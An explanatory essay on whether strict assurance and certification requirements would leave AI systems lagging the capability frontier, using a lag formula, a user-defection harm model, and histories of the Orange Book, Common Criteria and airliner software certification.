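# Would high assurance requirements hold AI systems behind the capability frontier?

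## How assurance requirements can create a capability lag

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence that others can check, that a system has a stated property such as safety. Regulators have long required it for aircraft and nuclear plants. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would likewise let developers put an AI system into serious use only after producing strong evidence that it is safe. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI in defence and safety-critical work must meet the risk thresholds that democratic societies settled on for earlier technologies, especially nuclear power. This requirement would also cover foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks.

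Critics argue that collecting the evidence takes time and AI keeps improving in the meantime, so verified systems would trail the best available ones by years. This capability lag is the gap, in time or performance, between the best certified system and the best system available without certification. Critics add that users would turn to unverified systems instead of waiting, which could leave the public worse off than under a weaker rule.

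The objection combines two separate claims, one about lag and one about displacement. An industry can have a long lag but hardly any displacement because users have no legal alternative, or a short lag but plenty of displacement because the certified product costs too much.

### Evidence, certificates and levels of rigour

NIST, the US standards agency, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim. The wording comes from an international standard whose current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), bases assurance on claims about a system, evidence for them, and an argument that connects the two. Assurance is therefore separate from how good the system is. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, distinguish a judgment about the system, such as that its chance of a critical failure is below one in a billion per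 hour, from the assessors' confidence in that judgment, which might be 95%. A new system may be safe before anyone has grounds for saying so, and waiting for those grounds starts the capability lag.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have spent decades assuring critical systems, describe the work done during this delay. Engineers first describe the environment the system will work in and what it should do there. They search for hazards, write safety requirements to remove or reduce each one, and check that the requirements cover the hazards. They have to repeat these steps because safeguards can create new hazards. For example, a fire suppression system added to protect an electronics bay can itself fail. Only then do the engineers specify how the system will work, verify that the finished product matches the specification, and assemble the whole argument for outsiders to challenge.

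Engineers still verify aircraft software mainly through code review, automated code analysis and testing. They make little use of formal verification, which is machine-checked mathematical proof that software meets its specification. Bloomfield and Rushby call the usual methods slow and expensive, but report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a verification failure. The failures came earlier, in the requirements, as in the Boeing 737 crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. This matters for efforts to speed up certification, because the slowest and most expensive routine work has an excellent record and the remaining danger lies in setting requirements, which depends most on human judgment.

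All this is often gathered in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). AI developers have begun to write them too, though *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises those about AI alignment for departing from established safety engineering methods.

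Certification is the formal decision, by an authority or an accredited body, that the evidence meets a standard. Some industries call this validation, evaluation or authorization. The decision applies to a specific product in a specific use. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane. A manufacturer that changes the software therefore has to go back to the authority, or at least show why it doesn't need to.

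Authorities sort systems, or parts of systems, into levels according to the damage a failure could do, and demand more evidence at each higher level. The confidence required can differ by orders of magnitude between an everyday device and a critical one, and Bloomfield and Rushby stress that developers need different methods to reach the higher confidence, not just more effort with their everyday ones. Habli and colleagues add that novelty and uncertainty also raise the amount of evidence expected. This is a difficulty for AI because users most want the newest systems.

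In the tradition that Khlaaf and Myers West defend, engineers do not decide alone how safe a system must be. Their model is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people already accept in routine living. But he also held that in a democracy, the technologist's job is only to estimate the risks, while elected bodies and regulators decide which ones to tolerate.

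### Three sources of delay

Before a manufacturer can certify a product, the authority has to accept a method of showing that the product meets the requirements, called a means of compliance. One example is *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018), guidance from the European aviation regulator, EASA, for aircraft in which several functions share a computer. Manufacturers may propose another method, but they must then show an equivalent level of safety and get EASA's agreement for that product. A new technology may have no accepted method at all, and certification cannot start until somebody devises one. The industry standard behind EASA's guidance appeared in 2007, before multicore processors reached avionics. In *Incremental Assurance of Multicore Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)* (2021), Matthews and VanderLeest were still examining how to apply the standard to those processors.

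Regulators can shorten this wait by prescribing less. Habli and colleagues explain that British regulators moved towards setting goals and letting developers choose how to show they had met them, partly because detailed rules risk falling behind the state of the art in fast-changing industries. The authority must then judge each argument on its merits, and Habli and colleagues concede that robust evidence for the effectiveness of safety cases is lacking. For foundation models, the wait does not come only from how rules are written, and no one can estimate how many months it would last. Nobody understands in detail how a trained model produces its behaviour, and a general-purpose model has no fixed environment in which to look for hazards. Developers therefore resort to testing from outside, which Bloomfield and Rushby judge to provide very low confidence.

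Time-to-certify is easier to measure. It runs from the finished product to the certificate and includes evidence collection, the authority's review, and any repairs the review requires.

Another delay comes from the gap between certified versions, because manufacturers do not certify every version of a product. If each certificate is expensive, a sensible firm saves up its improvements and submits them together, and its customers run the old version until the next certificate arrives. This gap can matter almost as much as the time each certificate takes.

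### The arithmetic of the lag

Call the time-to-certify T and the interval between certified versions D. Suppose that T is 18 months and D is 24. A manufacturer finishes a version in January 2020 and receives its certificate in July 2021. On that day the best certified system is already 18 months old. The next version, finished in January 2022, gets its certificate in July 2023, and just before it arrives users are still running the system of January 2020, now 42 months old. Then the lag drops back to 18 months and starts to climb again. So the lag runs from T to T + D. Since it climbs steadily, its average lies halfway:

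average lag = T + D/2

With these figures, the average lag is 30 months. If the authority accepts old evidence for whatever has not changed, and this cuts T to 3 months and D to 6, the average lag falls to 6 months. All four inputs are illustrative. The last column uses a rate of progress explained below.

| Regime | T | D | Shortest lag | Average lag | Longest lag | Average lag in index points |
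|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recertification | 18 months | 24 months | 18 months | 30 months | 42 months | 35 |
| Incremental credit | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 7 |

Shortening T by a month reduces the average lag by a month, while shortening D by a month reduces it by only half a month. But a firm that starts its next version only after the last certificate arrives cannot make D shorter than T.

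The formula also slightly understates the lag of certified products, because it assumes that each version was as good as anything available on the day its makers finished it. If they had to simplify the design to make it certifiable, the resulting loss of capability adds to the lag. The formula also leaves out the wait for a means of compliance. During that wait, users of certified systems go without the new technology altogether, and their lag grows by a month every month. The formula applies only once the authority accepts a method.

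Whether 30 months is a long time depends on how fast the field moves. For AI, the most convenient measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining the results of many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI fitted a straight line through the models that held the record on release. Since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, the line has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with about 6 points a year for earlier models. At the current rate, an average lag of 30 months puts systems 35 points behind the frontier, and a lag of 6 months puts them 7 points behind. At the older rate, the same lags would have been 15 and 3 points. Because progress has sped up, a certification process that takes as long as it did before can now leave systems more than twice as far behind.

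The rate of 14 points a year may already be out of date. Epoch AI took its data on 1 September 2026, and on 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The fitted line gives about 168 for that date, so the model arrived about five months ahead of the trend, at the top of the range that Epoch AI's method allows for. A change in the scoring method explains little of this, since it moved scores by only about one point on average. Measured from Claude Fable 5, which scored 162 in June, the frontier rose at almost 28 points a year, and at that pace both lags in the table would double. But Bogaart and colleagues warn that the new score is a single data point, and two releases from one company are weak evidence of a trend. Fourteen points a year remains the best-supported figure, though it is more likely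 to be too low than too high.

Thirty months before the release of Claude Fable 5, the best model on the index was the original GPT-4, which scored about 36 points lower than Claude Fable 5. Six months before the release, the best was GPT-5.2 Pro or its immediate predecessor, which scored 7 to 10 points lower. Users under the two regimes would have had roughly these systems in June 2026.

The gap in index points does not show how much a lag matters to users. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard that the organisation sets for an employee. Users lose something from a lag only on tasks that the newest system can do and the certified one cannot.

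Khlaaf and Myers West doubt that military AI has shown capabilities fit for its purposes, and they expect weakly assured models in critical infrastructure to give adversaries vulnerabilities to exploit. If they are right, a country that waits for assurance evidence loses little useful capability and avoids considerable risk. However, they wrote in April 2025, when the best model scored nearly 30 points below the current record. Their concern about exploitation still applies, but their doubt about usefulness needs newer evidence.

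### Shortening the delays

Incremental credit means accepting earlier evidence for the unchanged parts of a modified system, so that only the change needs new evidence. Under EASA's rules for shared avionics computers, for example, a supplier can earn "compliance credit" for the computing platform by itself, and other suppliers can earn it for the applications that run on the platform. If the credit is partial, somebody must meet the remaining objectives later. The platform's maker lists every setting and usage rule under which the evidence holds, and each application has to stay within that list. If one of six applications changes, its supplier verifies the new version and shows that it still meets the platform's conditions. The other five do not go through verification on the complete system again.

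This shortens T directly because there is less evidence to collect and review. It also tends to shorten D, because manufacturers have less reason to save up improvements when certificates are cheaper.

The credit is only as good as the grounds for believing that the unchanged parts are unaffected. That is far from obvious on a shared computer, where a new moving-map program might tie up the processor when a flight display needs it. Engineers address this with partitioning, which separates the parts of a system so that a fault in one cannot affect another. EASA requires this isolation to hold even when hardware fails or the software contains design errors, and to match what separate hardware would have provided.

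Good partitions limit the lag in two ways. They make incremental credit believable, which preserves the saving in T. They also let the authority certify each part to its own level and on its own schedule, so the manufacturer can release new versions of the less critical parts often without changing the critical core, which shortens D for those parts.

One use of partitioning can even avoid the wait for a means of compliance. If engineers can give only weak assurance for a complex component, they can add a runtime monitor, a simple verified component that watches the complex one and takes over when it leaves safe limits. The authority then needs an accepted method for the monitor, and for the claim that the monitor suffices, but needs much less evidence about the complex component. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this arrangement where a result is hard to produce but easier to check. It suits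 a nuclear reactor well, because a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity can show whether the plant is within safe limits. It is harder to identify equivalent measurements for a system that gives legal advice. Incremental credit is also hard to apply to machine learning, because retraining a neural network may change all of its internal parameters, which makes it unclear which part counts as unchanged.

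### When users go elsewhere

Suppose that these remedies fail and the lag stays long. Whether the strict rule still protects the public then depends on how many users leave, and a small model with invented numbers shows how. Let the harm per unit of use be 1 for strictly verified systems, 4 for moderately verified ones and 10 for unverified ones. Under a weaker rule everyone uses the moderately verified systems, and the average harm is 4. Under the strict rule a fraction d of users defect to unverified systems and the others comply, so the average harm is

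(1 − d) × 1 + d × 10 = 1 + 9d

This stays below 4 only if d is less than one third. If a tenth of users defect, the harm is 1.9, less than half of what the weaker rule allows. If half defect, the harm is 5.5, so the strict rule leads to more harm than the weaker one.

The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. If the harm of unverified systems is 31 rather than 10, the strict rule fails once a tenth of users defect. But the assumption that nobody defects from the weaker rule favors that rule. If a tenth of its users also turned to unverified systems with a harm of 10, its average harm would be 4.6, and the strict rule would do less harm until two fifths of its own users had left. So critics have to show that the strict rule drives away many more users than the weaker one, not just some, and that the systems those users choose are much more dangerous.

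The model takes the share of defectors as a given, but that share depends on the law and how well it is enforced. The model also holds each system's harm constant, although an ageing certified version may keep its known faults until the next certificate. Finally, it considers only total harm, whereas Starr described an individual-centred way of valuing risk in which disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. People also judge the same harm differently according to its source. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a judgment that death by autonomous vehicle is a hundred times less tolerable than death in an accident caused by a human driver. A public with such views might prefer the strict rule even at a defection rate where the weaker rule produces less total harm.

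The largest omission is benefit. Suppose that, on the same scale, a unit of use brings a benefit of 10 with the older, strictly verified systems and 14 with the newer, moderately verified ones. After subtracting the harm, the strict rule yields 9 and the weaker rule 10. The strict rule loses here even though everyone obeys it, because they have to wait for the newer systems. If the newer systems brought a benefit of only 12, the strict rule would win by 9 to 8. Some users will also keep their existing methods rather than wait for the certified system or adopt an unverified one. The accidents and missed diagnoses those methods cause will continue, but nobody will record them as harm from AI.

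## US security ratings for computers: the Orange Book and Common Criteria

In August 1983 the US Department of Defense published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria for rating the security of commercial computer systems. Most people called the criteria the Orange Book, after the cover. Evaluations could take years, certified products were often old by the time anyone could buy them, and government agencies bought uncertified ones. This history seems to fit the critics' objection very well, but the certified products had other problems too, so working out how much of the failure was due to delay takes some care.

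The criteria grew out of the armed forces' wish to keep top-secret files on computers that people with lower clearances also used, after time-sharing systems began to let many people use one computer at once in the 1960s. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, describe a 1972 Air Force study which reported that testers had defeated the security controls of every system they attacked, and that not having a secure system cost the Air Force $100 million a year. The study recommended a "security kernel", a small core that enforces security and that experts can analyse completely. Government contractors built the first kernels. In the late 1970s, the Department of Defense decided to rate products that ordinary vendors would build and sell, and in 1981 it opened a centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) to do the rating.

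### The classes from D to A1

Each class included the requirements of the class below it. The counts in the table come from *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, a history by Lipner, a security specialist who reviewed the criteria before publication and later managed a product aimed at the top class. The counts cover 1984 to 1998 and include databases, network components and repeat evaluations of the same product.

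| Class | Main addition | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| D | None (systems that failed to reach a higher class) | – |
| C1 | Users log in and decide who may use their files | 1 |
| C2 | Audit records trace actions to individual users | 32 |
| B1 | Security labels and mandatory controls | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy, and a search for covert channels | 6 |
| B3 | A security core kept separate from all other code | 5 |
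| A1 | A formally specified and verified design | 4 |

At C2, the owner of a file decides who may read it. Under the mandatory controls of B1 and above, the system grants or refuses access by comparing the file's label with the user's clearance. It also stops a program that handles secret data from writing to a file that users with lower clearance can read. A covert channel gets around such rules. For example, a program with access to secrets could occupy the processor until a particular clock time, and a program without access could read the message from the time its own turn began.

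For A1, the developer had to write a mathematical model of the security policy and a formal specification of the design, and prove with approved software tools that the design obeyed the policy. The proof did not cover the code, which the developer only had to compare informally with the specification. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that each specialist on one early project that did verify its code managed two to six lines a day, and that fewer than 200 people had the necessary skills. A class A2 for verified code was drafted but dropped because, according to Schaefer in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, it made no sense to define a class beyond the state of the art.

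Boyer and Moore, two specialists in automated proof, called the reliance on design proofs a "travesty". Peter Neumann, who had worked on a provably secure operating system, replied that by the time anyone had evaluated a system, its vendor would be three or four versions ahead, and that the quickest benefit came from finding flaws in the design. So even the strictest class left out evidence that would have taken too long to collect.

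The Orange Book's authors expected vendors to get their existing products rated C2, quickly add labels to reach B1, and meanwhile build new systems for the higher classes. Staff at NSA's centre called B1 "training wheels". Lipner counts 12 evaluations at C2 and three products at B1 by 1990. Only two general-purpose operating systems had passed at B2 or above: Multics, a time-sharing system that began as a research project at MIT, and Honeywell's SCOMP, which reached A1 in 1985. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP and never broke even on it.

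### Digital's VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), then a major computer maker, came close to selling a third. Steven Lipner, who wrote the history above, had the idea with Paul Karger in 1981, and a design study the next year found it practical.

DEC's customers ran two operating systems, VMS and ULTRIX-32, on its VAX computers. To support VMS programs on a conventional security kernel, DEC would have had to write an imitation of VMS, which would have cost an amount comparable to VMS itself, and revise it whenever VMS changed. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, by Karger, Zurko and colleagues, describes DEC's alternative, a virtual-machine monitor, which makes one computer behave like several. Each virtual machine ran its own copy of VMS or ULTRIX-32 with few modifications and carried its own security label. The kernel controlled which users and virtual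 machines could reach which disks, printers and terminals. An attacker who broke into one copy of VMS could at worst affect other virtual machines that shared a disk with it.

This partitioning seemed likely to limit the lag. The kernel imitated the VAX hardware, which changed much less often than the operating systems, so customers could in principle run a new version of VMS without changing the kernel, which was the part that needed proof.

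The engineering was hard. VMS used all four of the processor's privilege levels, but the kernel needed the most powerful one. The engineers fit VMS's four levels into the remaining three and changed the processor's microcode, its lowest layer of programming, to hide this from VMS. The kernel had nearly 49,000 executable statements, and the team expected its formal specifications to be about 12,400 lines long. Proving the code as well, at two to six lines a day, would have taken between 37 and 111 person-years.

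Every code change went through a design review and a code review. One set of tests ran for 30 hours. The development machine was kept in a locked room inside a locked laboratory. The team devised security seals for the hardware and cryptographic checks for the software to meet the A1 rules on delivery. The kernel delivered 30% to 90% of the capacity of ordinary VMS, depending on the workload, which was enough for about 40 engineers and managers to do their daily work on it.

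The prototype first ran VMS in July 1984, but full field tests outside the company began only in late 1989. DEC cancelled the product in 1990, while NSA was still evaluating it. Lipner, the manager responsible, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the market was too small. US export controls on B3 and A1 operating systems would have hindered sales even to NATO allies. The team had left out Ethernet networking to shorten development, and potential users objected. The VAX models that the kernel ran on had become slow and expensive compared with DEC's newest, and much of the world had moved from time-sharing to workstations. DEC had plans to address all these problems but was not convinced that sales would repay the cost. Some of Lipner's colleagues thought there were enough buyers.

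These explanations largely overlap. Slow development made the hardware old and led the team to leave out Ethernet, and both weakened demand. Lipner knew the business figures, but he also had a reason to defend his decision to cancel the product. Eight years passed between the idea and the field tests. Most of that lag arose while DEC was building the kernel, before time-to-certify would have begun, so faster evaluators could have done little to reduce it.

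Honeywell made a similar judgment about SCOMP. When it planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3. Honeywell dropped the formal proofs and aimed for B3.

### What LOCK cost

The best cost records come from LOCK, a secure system begun at Honeywell and continued at Secure Computing. In *TCSEC*, Smith (2013), who worked on the project, puts the labour for its security core at 211,000 hours, or about 105 person-years. The work included writing the system requirements, specifying the design in a formal language and proving by machine that the design obeyed the security policy. The engineers also checked that everything in the design was in the code and vice versa, then tested the result. When one of these checks exposed a flaw, they corrected every affected document and repeated the analyses. Smith's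 cost breakdown also covers encryption, conventional documentation and a layer that made the system look like Unix to its users.

Smith sorted the flaws in LOCK's separation of classification levels by the activity that exposed them, and compared formal assurance to a dog trained to sniff out drugs, which finds only what it looks for. The project team also built a mail guard on LOCK to pass email between classified and less classified networks. A 90-day study of the guard counted flaws of every kind, and the testing team found far more than the assurance team. The assurance work may still have been worthwhile, because testing can easily miss a leak between classification levels. But the proofs gave no protection against the other flaws, which users would also have run into.

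LOCK never completed an A1 evaluation. Its developers expected NSA to pay for one, and NSA was unwilling to. NSA adopted the mail guard anyway because it accepted the assurance argument, and Smith heard that military command centres were still using it around 2007. But the software was hard to move to newer hardware, and NSA did not want to repeat the work with a more portable version.

Roger Schell, deputy director of NSA's centre when it wrote the criteria, disputed the LOCK figures. He told Smith that they were completely different from what he had seen on other A1 projects, notably Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network. Schell concluded that the LOCK team had not followed the A1 process correctly. Smith disagrees, noting that Schell had no documents to support the claim and that peer-reviewed papers on LOCK contradict it. Smith's records are better evidence than Schell's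 recollection, but one project cannot establish what A1 normally cost. Blacker also took years. Its development began in 1984, and it received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation.

### Slow evaluations and old versions

NSA's centre charged vendors nothing for an evaluation, so their costs came from staff, documents and waiting. Much of the waiting was for decisions about what the criteria meant. For example, the criteria required access controls on "named objects", but evaluators and vendors could not agree on what counted as one. Even the people who had written the criteria often disagreed when asked. Evaluators therefore treated each interpretation as a legal precedent and sent it through rounds of comment and revision. Schaefer, who was the centre's chief scientist, recalls that this took weeks, months or even years, and that the answers always seemed to add requirements.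 Sometimes a vendor cancelled a project because the hardware had become obsolete during the wait.

Early drafts of the Orange Book named IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as an example of C2, but it received only the lower C1 rating. Lipner and Schaefer give different reasons, but in both accounts IBM preferred performance to the higher rating. Lipner recalls that RACF did not guarantee that new files were free of data from deleted ones, a control that IBM's engineers thought would slow the system too much. Schaefer instead blames IBM's decision to let customers switch off the audit records, since keeping them also slowed the system.

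Evaluations took so long that the certified version was several maintenance releases behind the one on sale. The centre responded with the Ratings Maintenance Program, an early form of incremental credit for new releases, but it covered only the lower classes. While Schaefer was there, the staff could not agree on how to apply it at B2 and above, where evaluations required the most evidence and the credit would have saved the most work.

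MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. The requirements and the evaluation made products expensive and outdated, so government agencies, the customers the programme was meant to serve, chose cheaper and newer ones. Low sales then raised the cost of each secure system further. Agencies would ask for strong security in their requests for proposals and later waive it. Schaefer and colleagues could not persuade even the centre's director, or most of its office chiefs, to use a commercial product from the centre's list.

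### From "C2 by '92" to the Common Criteria

In the late 1980s the centre lowered its aim and adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". A 1987 policy required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems. Because most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, agencies could hardly avoid buying one. Evaluations increased, and 28 of the 76 in Lipner's table date from 1994 and 1995. But the ratings did not always cover the products as people used them. In 1996, Windows NT's C2 rating applied only to stand-alone machines with their floppy drives disabled.

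European governments had meanwhile written their own criteria, which rated a product's security functions separately from the strength of the evidence for them. The Orange Book required both more functions and stronger evidence for higher ratings, so a simple device with few functions could not earn a high rating however strong its evidence was. The Common Criteria, an international scheme that replaced both sets of rules around 1999, largely follow the European approach. Makers of small separation kernels later used that approach to earn high ratings.

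Under the Common Criteria, the vendor lists the product's security claims in a "security target", and an accredited laboratory checks them at one of seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). EAL1 requires basic functional testing, EAL4 adds a methodical review of the design, and EAL7 requires formal verification of the design. Participating countries accepted each other's certificates up to EAL4, which spared vendors duplicate evaluations. The certificate covers only the listed claims, and a vendor may withdraw a flawed feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it.

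From July 2002, US policy required evaluated products in national security systems, though it also accepted validated cryptographic modules. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), an audit for Congress, examined the effects. Of 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, 10 said the listed products were not the latest versions, and 7 said the list lacked products they needed. According to Smith's summary of GAO's figures, an EAL4 evaluation took 9 to 25 months and cost $150,000 to $350,000. Laboratories told GAO that vendors needed about six months on average to prepare the documents before testing could start.

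GAO warns that the range is approximate because vendors and laboratories start counting at different points. If a vendor certified a new version every 24 months, the range would imply an average lag of 21 to 37 months. The policy let agencies ask to defer compliance when evaluated products did not include the most current technology. Outside government, most vendors sold products without a certificate. Smith estimates that only 3% to 6% of the security products reviewed in trade magazines in 2003 and 2004 had been evaluated, and perhaps 20% of firewalls.

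Staffing problems added to the wait. The government's validators, who review the laboratories' work, needed 12 to 24 months of training, and the programme lost about ten of them in fiscal year 2005. The number of products in evaluation rose from about 20 in 2002 to 142 by February 2006.

Vendors could reduce the lag by entering evaluation before they released the product, as one vendor GAO visited had done. For later versions, they could ask to have only the changes validated. GAO calls this the Assurance Maintenance Program, and the Common Criteria now use the term assurance continuity. The vendor had to submit a plan for maintaining the product and a report of what it would maintain. Good design could also reduce the work, since the laboratory might not have to examine the whole product if a few modules performed all the security functions. But the Assurance Maintenance Program evidently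 did not keep the list current, either because too few vendors used it or because it saved them too little.

### Delay, weak demand and doubtful benefits

Delay was probably not the main cause of failure. SCOMP had the highest rating two years after the criteria appeared, but hardly anyone bought it. C2 products went through the same slow interpretations, yet they multiplied once agencies were required to have them.

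Lipner puts more of the blame on the features. By 1990 it was clear that commercial customers did not need mandatory controls and would not use them. Military users struggled with them too. In an experiment by the Naval Research Laboratory, a message system based on the standard security model was almost unusable. Banks cared about security, but worried more about unauthorised changes to data than about secrecy. According to *NetTop 8 Years Later*, a retrospective on a later NSA project, the government market was far too small to influence successful vendors, and even the national security community chose commercial products for their functions and low cost, despite repeated warnings about security.

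Certification delays ended some products and gave uncertified ones time to get ahead. But faster certification would not have made customers want the controls that SCOMP offered.

Lipner's more serious criticism is that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others when independent researchers began to expose security problems in commercial products in the late 1990s. If certified products are no safer, users who wait for them lose capability without gaining security. But very few products had ever reached the higher levels, so this evidence mostly concerns the lower ones, and it is little help in judging whether an A1 system would have resisted the same attacks.

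GAO found some benefits at the lower levels. Officials said an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average, and 15 of the 18 agencies reported gains such as help with purchasing decisions. But nobody had measured whether the programme made products more secure. The laboratories had data on the flaws they found, but nondisclosure agreements with vendors kept the programme from collecting it.

The countries in the Common Criteria eventually concluded that detailed examinations based on extensive design documents brought no benefit. They began to specify narrow security features for each type of product, and tests for those features. In early 2014 the US scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and it limited operating system evaluations to tightly specified tests of particular features. Unlike incremental credit,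 this approach reduces the work by requiring less evidence. An updated version of SCOMP was the only high-assurance system from the Orange Book era still on sale that year.

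## Airliner software and multicore processors

Airliner software shows how far certified systems fall behind when users have almost no alternative. An airline cannot legally carry passengers on a plane with a flight display that no aviation authority has approved, whereas US government agencies could buy computers without a security rating, and many did.

Manufacturers usually get approval for airliner software by following DO-178C, a standard that the US industry body RTCA published in December 2011. The first edition dates from 1982. Both the FAA and EASA accept the standard as a means of compliance, though it is not law.

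### From requirement to code to test

Engineers first ask what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed or gave wrong output. The worst plausible consequence sets the software's level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Main evidence added | Lines of code per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | Tests showing that each condition in a decision matters | 3–12 |
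| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | Tests of every branch, more independent review | 8–20 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Tests of detailed requirements, reaching every statement | 15–40 |
| D | Minor | Tests of high-level requirements, with traceability | 25–64 |
| E | None | None | – |

The standard has 71 objectives for level A, most of them about verification, 69 for level B and 62 for level C.

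Ground spoilers are panels on a wing that destroy lift after landing. A high-level requirement for their software might allow them to extend only if the aircraft is on the ground and either the pilot has pulled a lever or the automatic mode is on. Detailed requirements then define which sensor signals count as "on the ground". Programmers write code for each detailed requirement, and testers write tests from the requirements, not from the code. The developer records every link in both directions, which reveals untested requirements and code that no requirement calls for. At level C and above, the developer has to remove such code unless there is a documented reason to leave it in the software but switched off.

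Structural coverage measures how much of the code these tests reach. At level C they must run every statement, and one test that extends the spoilers runs the command that moves them. Level B also needs a test in which the spoilers stay closed. At level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough:

- On the ground, with the lever pulled and the automatic mode off, the spoilers extend.
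- In flight, with the same settings, they stay closed, so the ground signal matters.
- On the ground, with neither the lever nor the automatic mode, they stay closed, so the lever matters.
- On the ground, with the automatic mode alone, they extend, so that mode matters too.

A rule with n conditions has 2ⁿ combinations, but level A can need as few as n + 1 tests.

### What the evidence costs

The rates in the table come from a 2009 study of certification costs that the avionics maker Rockwell Collins wrote for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. At the level A rate, a program as long as DEC's security kernel for the VAX would take roughly 19 to 74 person-years. Specialists who proved code in the Orange Book era were not much slower than the level A rate.

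Consultants often quote a much lower overhead. Hilderman's *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* puts it at 25% to 40% of software engineering costs. By contrast, Aviation Week's *WHILE IT MIGHT TAKE ONLY ONE MAN-YEAR* reports that level A code that takes one person-year to write could take another six to ten person-years to certify.

The two figures have different baselines. Hilderman compares certified projects with those of a company that already writes requirements, reviews designs and tests thoroughly. Aviation Week's figure compares certification with writing the code alone. If such a company spent four person-years on requirements, design and testing for each person-year of coding (an invented figure), a project with one person-year of coding would take five person-years ordinarily and seven to eleven if certified, or 40% to 120% more. Solcept's *What is the Development Effort?*, a comparison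 by an engineering firm, shows the same effect. If ordinary product development costs 1, disciplined development costs 3 and levels A and B cost 7. Certification at those levels therefore costs seven times as much as ordinary development but a little over twice as much as disciplined development.

But the baseline does not fully explain why the estimates differ. The Eurocontrol study's baseline is about as disciplined as Hilderman's, yet Solcept reads the study as finding an overhead of 100% to 190%. Hilderman's own figures are also inconsistent with his headline estimate. He says level D costs 15% more than the baseline and level C costs 35% more than level D, which already makes level C 55% more expensive than the baseline.

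Neither estimate rests on published project records. Hilderman draws on consulting work by his firm, which also sells training in the standard. The Eurocontrol study cites industry averages without giving a source. The higher range seems more accurate, because Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reports that certification costs at Rockwell Collins eventually exceeded product development costs. This is weak confirmation, though, because Rockwell Collins also wrote the Eurocontrol study.

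Level A also costs five to eight times as much per line as level D at the study's rates, but only about one and a half times as much by Hilderman's steps. Part of this gap is probably because flight control software would be harder to write than a maintenance log under any standard.

### Several functions on one computer

Avionics makers used to give each function its own box, with its own processor, power supply and wiring. Boeing changed this substantially with the 777, where a cabinet built by Honeywell ran both the main flight displays and the maintenance systems (Reeve 2024, *Pitfalls of Designing, Developing, and Maintaining Modular Avionics Systems*). This design, called integrated modular avionics, saves weight and power. But it depends on partitioning, which keeps programs from interfering with each other. Without it, every program on the computer would have to meet the assurance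 level of the most critical one.

Under ARINC 653, an industry standard for operating systems on these computers, each function runs in its own partition, with a fixed allocation of memory that other partitions cannot alter. The company that integrates the system writes a fixed, repeating timetable for the partitions. In a cycle of 50 milliseconds (ms), for example, a level A flight display might get 20 ms, flight management 15 ms and a level D maintenance recorder 5 ms, with 10 ms spare. The operating system stops each program at the end of its window, even if it hasn't finished, so a recorder stuck in a loop uses only its own 5 ms.

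The operating system has to meet the highest assurance level of any program it separates, because all of those programs depend on it. This is expensive, but suppliers can sell the same evidence many times. *Civil Certification of Multi-core Processing Systems in Commercial Avionics* (Radack, Tiedeman and Parkinson, 2018) describes how the software company Wind River spreads the cost over its customers this way. Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, has partitioned systems in service on dozens of aircraft types.

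Partitioning leaves some shared risks. The FAA's draft circular *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)* warns that a fault in the common hardware can disable several functions at once, and that identical modules can share a design error.

### Credit for unchanged parts

RTCA's DO-297 of 2005 is the US edition of the standard behind EASA's guidance on shared computers. The makers of the computer and of the applications earn credit toward certification separately, and each application's supplier must state how much memory and processing time the application needs. The integrator then checks the complete set of applications on the computer, and the aircraft manufacturer checks the system in the aircraft. DO-297 also covers changes and reuse. The FAA can issue an acceptance letter for a single component, and its maker can then use the letter in later projects.

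The FAA's standard equipment approvals cover avionics functions on particular hardware, so they don't cover an operating system by itself. Companies had long reused software, but they negotiated credit for the earlier certification work with local FAA offices on each project. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) describes the FAA's remedy, a letter of acceptance for a software component that several manufacturers can use.

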